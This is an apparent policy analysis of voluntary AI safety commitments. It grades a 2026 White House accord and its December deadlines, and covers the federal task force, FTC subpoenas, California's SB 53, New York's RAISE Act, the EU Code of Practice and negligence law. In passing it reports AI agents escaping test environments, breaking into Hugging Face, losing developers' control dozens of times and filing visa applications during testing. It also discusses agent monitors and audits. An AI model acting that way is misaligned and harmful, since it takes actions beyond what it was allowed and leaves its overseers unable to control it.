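An outside interpreter can give vague words a clearer meaning, as American courts did in competition law. The Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements "in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains trade a little, since a shop that agrees to buy from one baker buys less from another. The courts therefore read the Act as covering only unreasonable restraints. In later cases they decided that some practices, such as price-fixing between competitors, were always illegal. The wording of the ban stayed vague, but businesses could learn what it meant from earlier judgments.

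This worked because the firms under suspicion did not control the process. Others could bring a case and force them to produce evidence. The judges gave public reasons, which later judges generally followed, and a firm that disliked a ruling could not rewrite the Act.

A company that interprets its own vague promise has none of these constraints. Suppose it has promised extra safeguards for any model that gives novices "significant" help with a dangerous task. In a hypothetical trial, 10% of novices succeed without the model and 16% succeed with it. The company might honestly conclude that six percentage points are not significant. But it decides this after seeing the result, while a release is waiting, and it need not explain its reasoning to anyone. If the next model adds nine points, the company can decide that nine is not significant either.

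An outside interpreter that had ruled on the first model would find this harder. If it had decided that six points were significant, it would have to treat nine the same way or explain the difference. If it had decided that they were not, critics could at least hold it to the reasons it had given. Its rulings would gradually give the word "significant" a meaning that the company had not chosen.

The earlier worked example gives a rough idea of the effect. In that example, vague wording left the company with only a 10% chance of being caught, too low to deter a breach. Suppose a respected interpreter rules on such cases, and its rulings persuade people two times in three. With the same 60% chance that outsiders notice the conduct, the chance of being caught rises to 40% and the expected loss to 160, more than the 100 the company would gain. The company would still lose less by amending the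 promise than by breaching it, unless the interpreter also had a say in amendments.

Courts would be too slow to interpret most safety promises. Competition cases can take years, while a company may decide on a release within weeks. An interpreter would need to know the company's systems before a dispute began, which is a good argument for using evaluators who already work inside the company. These evaluators currently have access to the systems but no authority to decide whether a promise has been kept. For example, METR can write that "roughly two" would be a better description than "less than two", but Anthropic decides whether a model has crossed the threshold.

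A company unwilling to accept outside rulings could at least publish its own interpretations. Each time its safety officer interprets an unclear clause, it could disclose the question, the answer and the reasons before releasing the model. The company would keep the power to interpret, but outsiders could see whether it later read the same clause differently for a more profitable model.

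## A worked example: the White House accord of 2026

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence has one page of text and one of signatures, so a reader can grade every clause for obligation, precision and delegation. On 3 December 2026, nine weeks after the signing, the White House published deadlines for the accord's main promises. Grading the accord before and after that date shows how much deadlines can change its grades.

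### The text and its signatories

Six company leaders signed the accord with President Trump on 29 September. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists them as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk of xAI (the White House now lists Musk's company as SpaceX). According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the meeting but did not sign. Both companies had joined the 2023 commitments.

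The heart of the accord is a list of four "layers of controls and audits", which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes almost in full. Each company should:

- use "robust internal controls" to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, and to "ensure" that they do not break into technical systems or use them "in unintended ways";
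- "empower an internal team" to check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems;
- work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", who assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended";
- designate "an independent committee of the board of directors" to oversee the controls, receive reports from the auditors and make sure that the company fixes what they find.

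The signatories also promise to "meet regularly to establish standards and best practices". They add that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", which does not commit anyone to supporting a bill.

None of the four layers requires a company to hold back a model while it fixes a problem. The 2023 commitments did not require this either, but under the Seoul text companies at least promised to withhold a model in the extreme case.

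### The grades in September

Critics rated the accord very low on obligation. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, Connor Martin points to the sentence that introduces the four layers, "we believe each company should implement". Martin used to negotiate security agreements with companies for CFIUS, the US committee that reviews foreign investment. He writes that any government lawyer would strike "believe" and "should" from such an agreement because they are unfalsifiable. He also notes that the word "will" appears only in the promise to meet.

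"Companies should" is the weakest wording on the scale used here for the other texts, but Martin's reading gives too little weight to the accord's closing sentence. There the signatories write that "each of our companies are committed to doing this", meaning implementing the controls and audits, whether or not anyone requires it. The four layers are therefore a commitment by the six signatories and advice to other companies, so a signatory that never hired an auditor could not defend itself by pointing to the word "should".

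The commitment also has no competitor clause and no capability threshold. Zee News' *Pace yourself vs Stop Frankenstein* reports that, before the signing, OpenAI's Sam Altman criticised companies that offer to be responsible only if others are, and said "There should be no qualifier on that". The four layers meet that standard, but in September they had no date.

| Part of the accord | Words that decide the grade | Obligation | Precision | Delegation |
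|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | "robust"; "areas like"; "unintended ways" | Firm, but undated | Low | None |
| Internal team | "empower"; "operating as intended" | Firm, but undated | Low to moderate | None |
| External auditor | "independent"; "auditor or evaluator" | Firm, but undated | Low to moderate | Some monitoring |
| Board committee | "independent committee of the board" | Firm, but undated | Moderate | None |
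| Standards meetings | "will meet regularly" | Firm | Low | None to outsiders |
| Later legislation | "may make sense" | None | Low | None |

Promises to create something get the highest precision grades. It is clear whether a company has a board committee for this purpose, although people could argue about whether its members are independent. The internal controls get the lowest grade of the four layers. Governance specialist Luiza Jarovsky, quoted in Nautilus' *“Morally Binding” AI Safety Pledge Mocked*, points out that the accord doesn't define "alignment" or "robust internal controls" and proposes no way to measure them.

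The words about hacking look like an exception, because they describe a result that outsiders could recognise. On a strict reading, a signatory breaks its promise if its model breaks into somebody else's system, since it undertook to "ensure" that this would not happen. On a milder reading, it promised only to have robust controls with that purpose, and robust controls can still fail. The signatories probably meant the milder reading. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all recently disclosed cases in which their models reached beyond test environments, so under the strict reading they would have been guaranteeing an outcome they had good reason to doubt they could deliver.

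The promise to meet has the firmest verb, but "regularly" could mean every week or every two years. The clause doesn't give any company the right to inspect another, although Trump told reporters that the companies were "really going to be policing each other", according to *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model* (Sanger, 2026). It does give the signatories real power to write further standards together, but that power stays with the companies. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) warns that the meetings may raise antitrust concerns and notes that plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to slow AI development. The companies therefore have a legal reason to keep their discussions narrow.

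The eight-row table allows only high and low grades, so the accord belongs in row VIII, which is low on all three dimensions and has the Group of Seven as an example.

### What "morally binding" adds

When reporters asked whether the accord was binding in any way, Trump replied, "I think it's morally binding", according to Common Dreams' *'As Dangerous As It Is Absurd'* (2026). His answer implies that it isn't legally binding. Trump signed the document, but Martin notes that it has neither the force of law nor that of an executive order.

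The phrase is accurate in the everyday sense. Six leaders said publicly that their companies were committed to doing something, so they ought to do it. But this duty comes from the accord's closing sentence and would exist even if Trump had not commented.

His comment could still make a breach riskier for a company. A president who has called a promise morally binding would find it awkward to defend a company that openly broke it, and companies that need permits, contracts and export licences have reason to avoid annoying him. But nobody is appointed to judge whether a moral duty has been met, so Trump can decide for himself whether a company has let him down. The vaguer the clause, the easier it is for him to decide that it hasn't. On the day of the signing he already saw "tremendous self-policing", which suggests he would not judge companies strictly.

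Eastland reports that he also told reporters the accord was "almost like a constitution". The comparison fits the US Constitution poorly, because courts interpret that document and amending it requires a demanding procedure. No outside body interprets the accord's four layers, and the six companies could replace them by signing another page.

### What the auditor can do

The external auditor is the only outsider with a task under the accord. Each company hires its own auditor, which puts pressure on the auditor's independence. The auditor's role is further limited because it assesses whether controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what the controls are meant to do.

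Two hypothetical companies show the problem. Company A sets up a monitor to review one in every hundred actions its AI agents take. The monitor does this, so the auditor finds that the control is operating as intended. Company B sets up a monitor to review every action, but it breaks down one day in ten, so B's auditor has to report a failure. A gets the better report even though it reviews 1% of its agents' actions and B reviews about 90%.

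A common test would solve this by measuring both companies against the same requirement. A financial auditor can check a company's accounts against published accounting rules, but Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord neither creates a common, government-appointed auditor nor specifies a single testing method. The signatories' meetings might eventually produce a shared standard. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* notes that AI systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them, so the standard would need frequent revision.

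The accord also does not require companies to publish their audit results, according to PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House's Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached*. The reports go to the board committee. The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* reports that the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna welcomed the auditors but wants them to report to a federal agency instead of the company's leaders. Some evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI have the right to publish their findings, but that right comes from their own contracts.

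Press coverage sometimes overstated the auditors' power. The accord's clause on auditors does not mention embedding or whistleblowing, but Sanger writes that the companies committed to embedding outside experts who could blow the whistle, an idea he traces to International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors. The confusion may come from Altman and Amodei's promise of embedded evaluators earlier in September.

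So the auditor shares the power to monitor, but the accord gives it no power to publish, set rules or stop a release. It mainly influences the directors, who can't plausibly claim they weren't warned once an auditor has told them in writing that a control doesn't work.

### The grades after 3 December

The dates came from a meeting between the companies and the government's AI task force. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the White House published them that evening in a statement on X. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) quotes much of the statement.

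| Part of the accord | New promise | Deadline | What moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal team | "Form an internal team" | 31 December 2026 | Precision rose |
| External auditor | "Hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" | 31 December 2026 | Precision rose |
| Internal controls | Announce a roadmap and timeline | 31 December 2026 | Precision rose slightly |
| Internal controls | Have "minimum internal standards" in place | 31 January 2027 | Precision rose for timing, not content |
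| Board committee | "Will aim to have" it meet and review compliance | 31 January 2027 | Precision rose; the date itself is only an aim |
| Standards meetings | None | None | Nothing |

Precision rose most for the commitments on the team and the auditor. A company that has not hired an auditor by New Year will have missed the deadline. Outsiders may not find out, because the companies agreed to announce their roadmap but not the hiring of an auditor. Stan also notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, so a signed contract would be enough to meet the hiring deadline.

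The promise about controls has an exact date but almost no fixed content, because each company sets its own "minimum internal standards". The aim of the controls also changed slightly, from preventing models from accessing systems in "unintended" ways in the September wording to "unexpected" ways in December. "Unexpected" is the weaker word, since after a year of such incidents a company could expect its agents to break out occasionally without ever intending it, although this reads a lot into one word of a press statement.

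The companies' softest promise about the board committee concerns timing. They commit to designating a committee but only "aim" to have it meet by the end of January, wording on a par with "strive to". This is odd, since eight weeks is usually enough time to arrange a meeting. Perhaps the executives did not want to make promises on behalf of independent directors, or some of the companies do not yet have a suitable committee. The committee has the more specific job of reviewing the company's compliance with the accord, but this is not delegation, because its members are directors of the company.

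It is also unclear whose promises these are. Six leaders signed the September text, but the December wording comes from a White House statement about a meeting. In 2023 the White House's fact sheet described the companies' promises more strongly than the companies had, and a company that misses a deadline this time could claim that the White House again overstated what it had promised.

Delegation hardly changed, because no outsider gained the power to interpret the accord, publish an audit or stop a release. But the government now has a part in following up the accord, since officials agreed a date with six companies and can ask in January whether the companies met it. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes the news site Semafor's view that the meeting "adds heft to the agreement", which seems fair.

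A company could keep every commitment in the accord while changing almost nothing. It could give its existing safety group a new title and sign a contract on 30 December for an auditor to examine one monitoring tool at some point in 2027. Its roadmap could be a single page that schedules most controls for 2028, and its minimum standard could be that employees keep records of each model's tests. The board committee could meet in March, with the company explaining that it had aimed for January.

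Because of the dates, a signatory cannot comply by doing nothing. Anthropic and OpenAI probably have the least to do, since they already have internal safety teams and outside evaluators. A signatory such as SpaceX probably has more to do, since xAI's framework listed only what it "may" show outside teams. On the two-value scale, the promises about the team and the auditor now belong in row VII, which covers exact texts without legal force, and the rest of the accord stays in row VIII.

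### The task force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October. According to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, its leaders are Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence; Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff.

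Gold (2026) reports in *White House’s AI task force gets to work* that the task force adopted its charter on 15 October. It also commissioned a study from the president's council of science advisers on three kinds of risk: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and the control of models. It has 120 days to make its recommendations, so they are due in February 2027, shortly after the accord's last deadline.

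The task force's first action, which was unrelated to the four layers, was to tell AI companies to report any rogue behavior by their models and remedy it immediately, according to Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*. An Anthropic model had submitted visa applications to the State Department during testing. TRT Haber's *Anthropic'in yapay zekası sahte cinayet ihbarında bulundu* dates the instruction to 10 October and describes it as the start of mandatory accountability. That description goes too far, because a week later the task force was still only considering mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026).

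The task force has less power than the comparison with a police officer suggests. It can call companies to meetings, publish what they agree to, criticise them and recommend rules. A presidential announcement cannot give it the power to fine a company or block a model, because that power has to come from a statute. Its leaders do have legal powers in their other jobs. Ferguson's commission, for example, can act against deceptive business practices. The Justice Department has also set up a separate task force to coordinate its own criminal and civil AI cases and to act as its main contact with Clayton's group, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*. A company that ignores a request from Clayton's group therefore breaks no rule, but it does annoy officials who could investigate it for other conduct.

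Kupor has suggested a change that would raise the delegation grade more than the December dates did. It is so far only an idea from a CNBC interview, in which he said auditors could report to company boards while officials kept the ability to verify compliance and pursue enforcement, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. "We're not just going to sit around and wait" for companies to say they have done their work, he said.

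### The case for the accord and the case against it

Zuckerberg called the accord "a start" and wrote that it should give people more confidence that each company's technology will work as intended. Two weeks earlier, he had declined to join calls for a coordinated slowdown, arguing that AI companies already have the incentive to train their models safely and face "significant liability" if they don't, according to the Associated Press' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026). He added that Meta had delayed its Muse agent by several months for safety reasons without first asking its rivals to do the same. Huang said before the signing that market forces were enough and that no new laws were needed.

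Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, who used to work on AI policy at Google, gave a more detached version of this argument in WBOI's *Takeaways from Trump's summit with AI leaders* (2026). Companies want people to use their products, he said, and the public is very sceptical of AI. He also thinks many people at the companies are sincerely worried, having seen models more advanced than the public ones. A Reuters/Ipsos poll cited by The News International supports his point about the public. In it, three-quarters of Americans said AI firms had not done enough to prevent major damage.

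These incentives explain why a company would sign, but they explain less well why it would keep a control that delays a profitable product. They were also already in place when the summer's incidents happened. Sanger writes that, by the companies' own accounting, the layered warning systems of recent years have failed, and that the companies discovered virtually all the cases only afterwards. A defender of the accord could reply that its wording on hacking addresses exactly those failures, and that an outside auditor may find a weak control before an agent does.

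Most critics concentrated on what happens after a breach. Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney, told the BBC that the accord lets companies define safety on their own terms and sets out no consequences. She called it "deeply unimpressive", Nautilus reports. Martin argues that nothing in the accord changes the companies' commercial incentive to keep pushing ahead, and he finds it less detailed than the 2023 commitments. Ben Buchanan, who helped write those commitments, told Sanger that the Biden administration had recognised even then that voluntary pledges would not be enough.

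The critics are right about consequences and incentives, and the December deadlines address neither. But some critics overstate the case. The psychologist Gary Marcus summarised the accord as "We agree not to be regulated", but the text leaves room for later regulation, and two signatories, OpenAI and Anthropic, have since asked for more than it contains. On 30 November, Altman and Brockman called for shared limits on how capable AI may become relative to humans, and Amodei published his proposals for legislation. "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law," Amodei wrote, as quoted in Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article. Three days later, representatives of both companies attended the meeting that set the accord's deadlines. A company can keep a voluntary promise and ask for a law without contradicting itself, but doing both suggests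 that Anthropic and OpenAI do not expect the accord to restrain their rivals.

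## How outside law gives voluntary texts force

A company can be taken to court over a safety promise it never meant to be legally binding. The promise is still a public statement, and a misleading public statement can break consumer protection law. California now also penalises large developers for departing from their own safety frameworks. Elsewhere, a voluntary code can help a company show that it has met a legal duty, and voluntary standards can help a court decide how careful a company should have been.

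| Route | What must be shown | Who can act | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer protection law | A statement likely to mislead people about something that matters to them | Federal Trade Commission, state attorneys general and, in some states, private plaintiffs | A federal investigation and several state lawsuits |
| California's SB 53 | A departure from the company's own framework, or a materially false statement about it | California's attorney general | One public allegation, which the company disputes |
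| New York's RAISE Act | A failure to publish or report, or a false statement | New York's attorney general | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | A breach of the Act's duties | European Commission | Power to fine since August 2026 |
| Negligence | Carelessness that harmed someone the company had a duty to protect | Usually the injured person | One of the claims in a Florida lawsuit |

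### Consumer protection law

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. Under a policy it adopted in 1983, a statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that would affect their choices. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone.

A company can fail this test more easily with a claim about the present than with a promise about the future. "We test every model before release" is false if the company has skipped one. If the company promises "We will test every model" and later skips one, the FTC would normally have to show that the promise was misleading from the start, perhaps because the company had no staff to carry it out. The ranking of verbs by obligation therefore doesn't apply to this test. OpenAI's "We do not deploy" is weak as a promise, but it is also a factual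 claim that evidence could disprove.

CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reports that the FTC began its investigation in the summer of 2026 and subpoenaed both companies in October over possible consumer protection violations. Each subpoena is more than 50 pages long and covers safety incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing materials, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*. The FTC can use these documents to compare what the companies told the public with their own records. It has not publicly accused either company of breaking the law, and it could close the investigation without acting.

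The FTC could also rely on its power over unfair practices, which doesn't require a misleading statement. It has used its authority against companies that failed to take reasonable steps to secure customers' data. Those cases are a useful precedent because many of them relied on a company's own privacy policy, which, like a safety commitment, the company wrote itself. A first case of this kind usually ends in an order rather than a fine, but such orders commonly last 20 years, and a company that breaks one faces penalties. A settlement with the FTC could therefore turn a developer's voluntary promise into a legal duty.

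State attorneys general have similar powers and have moved faster. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, and on 3 August fifteen attorneys general wrote to OpenAI that it may have violated consumer protection law, among other statutes. The letter told OpenAI to preserve its records, including those about its public statements on the intrusion (Iowa Attorney General, 2026).

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed on 16 November, alleges that OpenAI misled the public with assurances that it ran its experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies". If the state can show that OpenAI did not do what it said, that is evidence that the assurances misled people, so the state does not need to prove that the policies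 were binding.

OpenAI's spokesperson said the suit appears to single out the company over a problem every major AI lab has identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He added that OpenAI had published detailed reports on the incident and strengthened its safeguards. No court has ruled on the claims.

The state wants a court to order changes at OpenAI and make it give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. It also seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. The total depends on what counts as a violation. OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted 80 violations against each of the two named defendants, the penalty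 would total $400,000. If it counted one violation for every customer a misleading statement reached, 100,000 customers would bring the penalty to $250 million per defendant.

California's Unfair Competition Law also lets private plaintiffs sue if they can show that they lost money or property. Four advocacy groups, including Public Citizen, have sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under it, arguing that the companies know they cannot control what they are building. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies heavily on the companies' own warnings. It quotes Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that AI will go "really, really badly", and a passage in Anthropic's prospectus about whether insurers could cover a catastrophic incident. California's case against OpenAI, by contrast, is based on statements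 that were allegedly too reassuring.

A state can also require a binding promise in return for something a company wants. OpenAI needed California's approval to restructure in 2025. According to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarises a Politico report, the resulting agreement was binding and required security commitments, including an internal committee to review each model's safety.

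### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, gives voluntary texts legal force most directly. It requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for managing catastrophic risk. A developer is large if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. A frontier model is one trained using more than 10^26 computing operations. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property, in a single incident.

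The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessments, security and the risks of using models internally. The statute sets no minimum for any of them, so a company chooses its own thresholds and safeguards, but it then has to follow what it wrote. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, which is up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity.

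In the vocabulary of legalization, SB 53 raises obligation, because a company now has a legal duty to comply with its framework. It also raises delegation, because a court can decide what the framework means if the attorney general sues. But it lets the company decide how precise its commitments are, so a company that promises only to "consider" testing is legally required to consider it, not to run a specific test.

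SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about compliance with the framework. A company has a defence if it made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable in the circumstances. That defence covers only statements, so a company that sincerely but wrongly believed it was following its framework could still owe a penalty for departing from it.

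The first public allegation of a breach came within six weeks. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing the model without the safeguards against misaligned behavior that the company's Preparedness Framework required at that level. OpenAI answered that these safeguards were necessary only for a model that also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said the model had not shown this ability in tests.

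OpenAI conceded the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the intent in the safety report it published with the model. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that the wording did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified the rule before the release and could not prove the model lacked autonomy. OpenAI said it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on indirect tests.

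Without SB 53, this would have been another dispute about what a company's policy meant, and only the company could have settled it. The statute lets a court make the final decision, but only if the attorney general brings a case. His office would not confirm or deny an investigation, and no penalty appears to have followed.

The Hugging Face intrusion exposed another limit. SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days, but most of the categories require death, injury or catastrophic harm. An attack that only compromises another company's servers might be reportable only under the remaining category, which covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. It is debatable whether the July agents did that.

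The penalty is also small for the companies it covers. One million dollars is 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company that counts as large. SB 53 does not specify how to count violations, so a long breach might cost more, but a single maximum fine would not deter a developer with a valuable model to release. Reputational damage from a court finding that the developer broke its word could matter more.

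Deterrence was only one aim of SB 53. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, describes the law as a way to produce evidence for later policy. The state trusts companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and gives public bodies some power to check. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, considers the law a very low floor because a company can adopt whatever plan it likes and change it when necessary, as long as it doesn't violate the plan or lie about it.

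### New York's RAISE Act and the EU Code of Practice

New York and Illinois have followed California. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups the three states' laws together as rules on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025. It will require large developers to publish their safety protocols and report serious incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee the companies.

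The version of the Act that the New York legislature first passed, in June 2025, would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor then negotiated amendments that removed the ban and brought the Act close to SB 53.

The European Union uses a voluntary text to add detail to binding duties. Its AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate and secure those models, reduce "systemic" risks and report serious incidents. The Act states these duties briefly and in general terms, and the Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains in much more detail how a company can meet them.

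Signing the Code is voluntary. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. The AI Act still applies to Meta. A company that does not sign must work out for itself another adequate way to meet its duties under the Act, and show the European Commission that it does so. A signatory can point to its adherence to the Code, and the Commission must take commitments under a code into account when it sets a fine.

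Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with €20 billion in turnover could be fined up to €600 million, several hundred times California's maximum for one violation. The Commission has been able to impose these fines only since August 2026.

The Code also includes a version of the strongest Seoul promise, in a form that a regulator can examine. Signatories commit to proceed with a model only if they find its systemic risks acceptable. As in Seoul, each company writes its own criteria for "acceptable". But it must send its framework and reasoning to the Commission's AI Office, which therefore also has the full argument and the authority to find it inadequate.

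In a letter about California's plans, OpenAI (2025) asked the state to treat a developer as compliant if it signed a parallel framework such as the Code or made a safety agreement with a federal agency. This would have spared companies from duplicating work. Read literally, the proposal would also have treated a company as compliant once it signed, even if it then broke its commitments. California accepted only a small part of the idea. Under SB 53, state officials may recognise equivalent federal rules on incident reporting, and a company that chooses that option breaks state law if it fails to meet the federal standard.

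### Negligence

Someone who suffers harm can sue for negligence without showing that anyone made a misleading statement. The plaintiff generally has to prove that the company owed a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused the harm. Voluntary standards matter mainly in deciding whether the company took reasonable care.

Courts often consider industry custom but don't treat it as decisive. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, two tugs without working radios missed a weather warning and lost their barges in a storm off the American coast. Few tug owners provided radios at the time, but the court still held the owners of the two tugs liable, reasoning that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. An AI company could therefore lose a case even if its safeguards matched those of every rival, and its position would be worse if they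 fell well below the common standard.

The judge in that case, Learned Hand, later put the test as a formula. A precaution is reasonable if its burden is less than the probability of the harm multiplied by the size of the loss. Suppose a $2 million monitoring system would prevent an accident that has a 1% chance of happening and would cost outsiders $500 million. The expected loss is $5 million, so a careful company would buy the system. Plaintiffs usually struggle to establish the probability, but a developer's published risk reports may already contain an estimate they could quote.

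A company's own policy can also serve as evidence. If the company leaves out a safeguard that its framework calls for, a plaintiff can argue that it knew what care required. Courts tend to treat such a policy as relevant but not decisive, partly because a firm should not be worse off for setting itself a higher standard than the law requires.

SB 53 helps plaintiffs a little. Its findings call creating, using and publishing frameworks "an industry best practice", which would help to show that a developer without one was careless. The finding would do much less to show that a particular test or safeguard was necessary, because it only concerns having a framework at all. SB 53 also preserves duties and remedies under other laws, so a developer cannot assume that following its framework protects it from a negligence claim.

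The other elements of a negligence claim are harder to establish. Courts have not settled how far an AI developer owes a duty to strangers whom its models harm, and they are often reluctant to compensate purely financial losses in negligence. The plaintiff also has to prove that the missing safeguard would have prevented the harm, which is difficult when even the developer doesn't fully understand why the model behaved as it did.

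Florida's suit against OpenAI and Sam Altman may settle some of this. The state filed it on 1 June 2026 with ten counts, including negligence, strict liability and deceptive practices, according to PPC Land (2026). In the complaint, the Florida Attorney General blames the "careless introduction" of ChatGPT for harms such as suicides and addiction among minors. A ruling on what care an AI developer owes the public would apply well beyond chatbots, even though these harms are not the catastrophic risks that frameworks cover.

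### What liability does to the wording

If a law punishes a company for breaking its own promises but sets no minimum for what it must promise, a weak promise carries the least legal risk. Suppose company A's framework requires an outside test before every release, and the company tests nine models but misses the tenth. Company B's framework says it will use outside testers "as appropriate", and it never uses them. Under SB 53, A may owe up to $1 million and B owes nothing, even though A protected the public better.

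SB 53 limits this a little. B must describe its approach to outside assessment and publish, with each new model, the extent to which outsiders took part, so anyone can see that it used none. But the only pressure on B to use outside assessors is the embarrassment of disclosing that, much as it was when the frameworks were purely voluntary.

Consumer protection law, by contrast, can penalize vague claims. A court asks how a reasonable person would understand a claim, so a company that advertises "robust" safeguards may be liable if it has hardly any, even if it never defined the word. A specific statement such as "we monitor 60% of our internal agents" is safer if it is true. A lawyer worried about both kinds of liability would cut back reassuring claims about the present and soften firm promises about the future, so frameworks would contain fewer of both.

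SB 53 also gives companies a reason to amend a promise rather than break it. A breach may bring a penalty, while a material change requires only that the company publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. The statute doesn't require advance notice, so a company could change a rule, release a model the next day and publish the change and its justification up to four weeks later. Anthropic's promise to publish a new version of its policy by the day it takes effect is stricter than the law.

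Companies have also responded by separating their legal duties from their voluntary commitments. Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect, and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary text that can go beyond the law. OpenAI separated its legal duties from its Preparedness Framework in May 2026, three months after a watchdog used an ambiguous sentence in that framework to allege a breach of the law. The allegation may have prompted the change, although OpenAI also had to consider its European duties and New York's coming law.

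Separate documents let a company describe an ambitious goal in the voluntary text without turning every missed target into a violation. Otherwise, it might not publish the goal at all. But the company also decides which promises go in which document, so it can put the procedures it is sure to follow in the enforceable one and keep the demanding ones in the voluntary one.

The separation may not work. SB 53 defines a framework by its content, as documented protocols "to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", and Anthropic's voluntary policy fits that description well. A prosecutor could argue that a company has to comply with every such document it publishes. The company would reply that the law requires one framework and that it has identified which one. Courts have not yet decided the question. In either case, the ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk applies to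 whatever a developer writes, so Anthropic could not legally claim to have followed its voluntary policy if it had not.

It is hard to tell how far liability has weakened the texts. Anthropic replaced its pause commitment in February 2026, less than two months after SB 53 took effect, but gave other reasons. xAI softened its framework in August 2025, before the governor had signed the bill. These cases suggest that companies also have reasons unrelated to the law for softening their wording.

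The lawsuit by Public Citizen and its allies may have a worse effect than SB 53. If plaintiffs open their case against a company with its own frank estimate of danger, its lawyers will want the next estimate to be less frank. Anthropic's promise to acknowledge significant risks from its models now exposes it to lawsuits as well as embarrassment.

### Whether voluntary promises prepare binding law or delay it

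SB 53 is good evidence that voluntary commitments can lead to binding law. The legislature found that the major developers had already established frameworks as a best practice, but that their reporting was not consistent enough and a mandatory standard was therefore necessary. It could require companies to write frameworks because several had shown that doing so was possible. The European Code similarly calls for documents that the leading developers were already producing.

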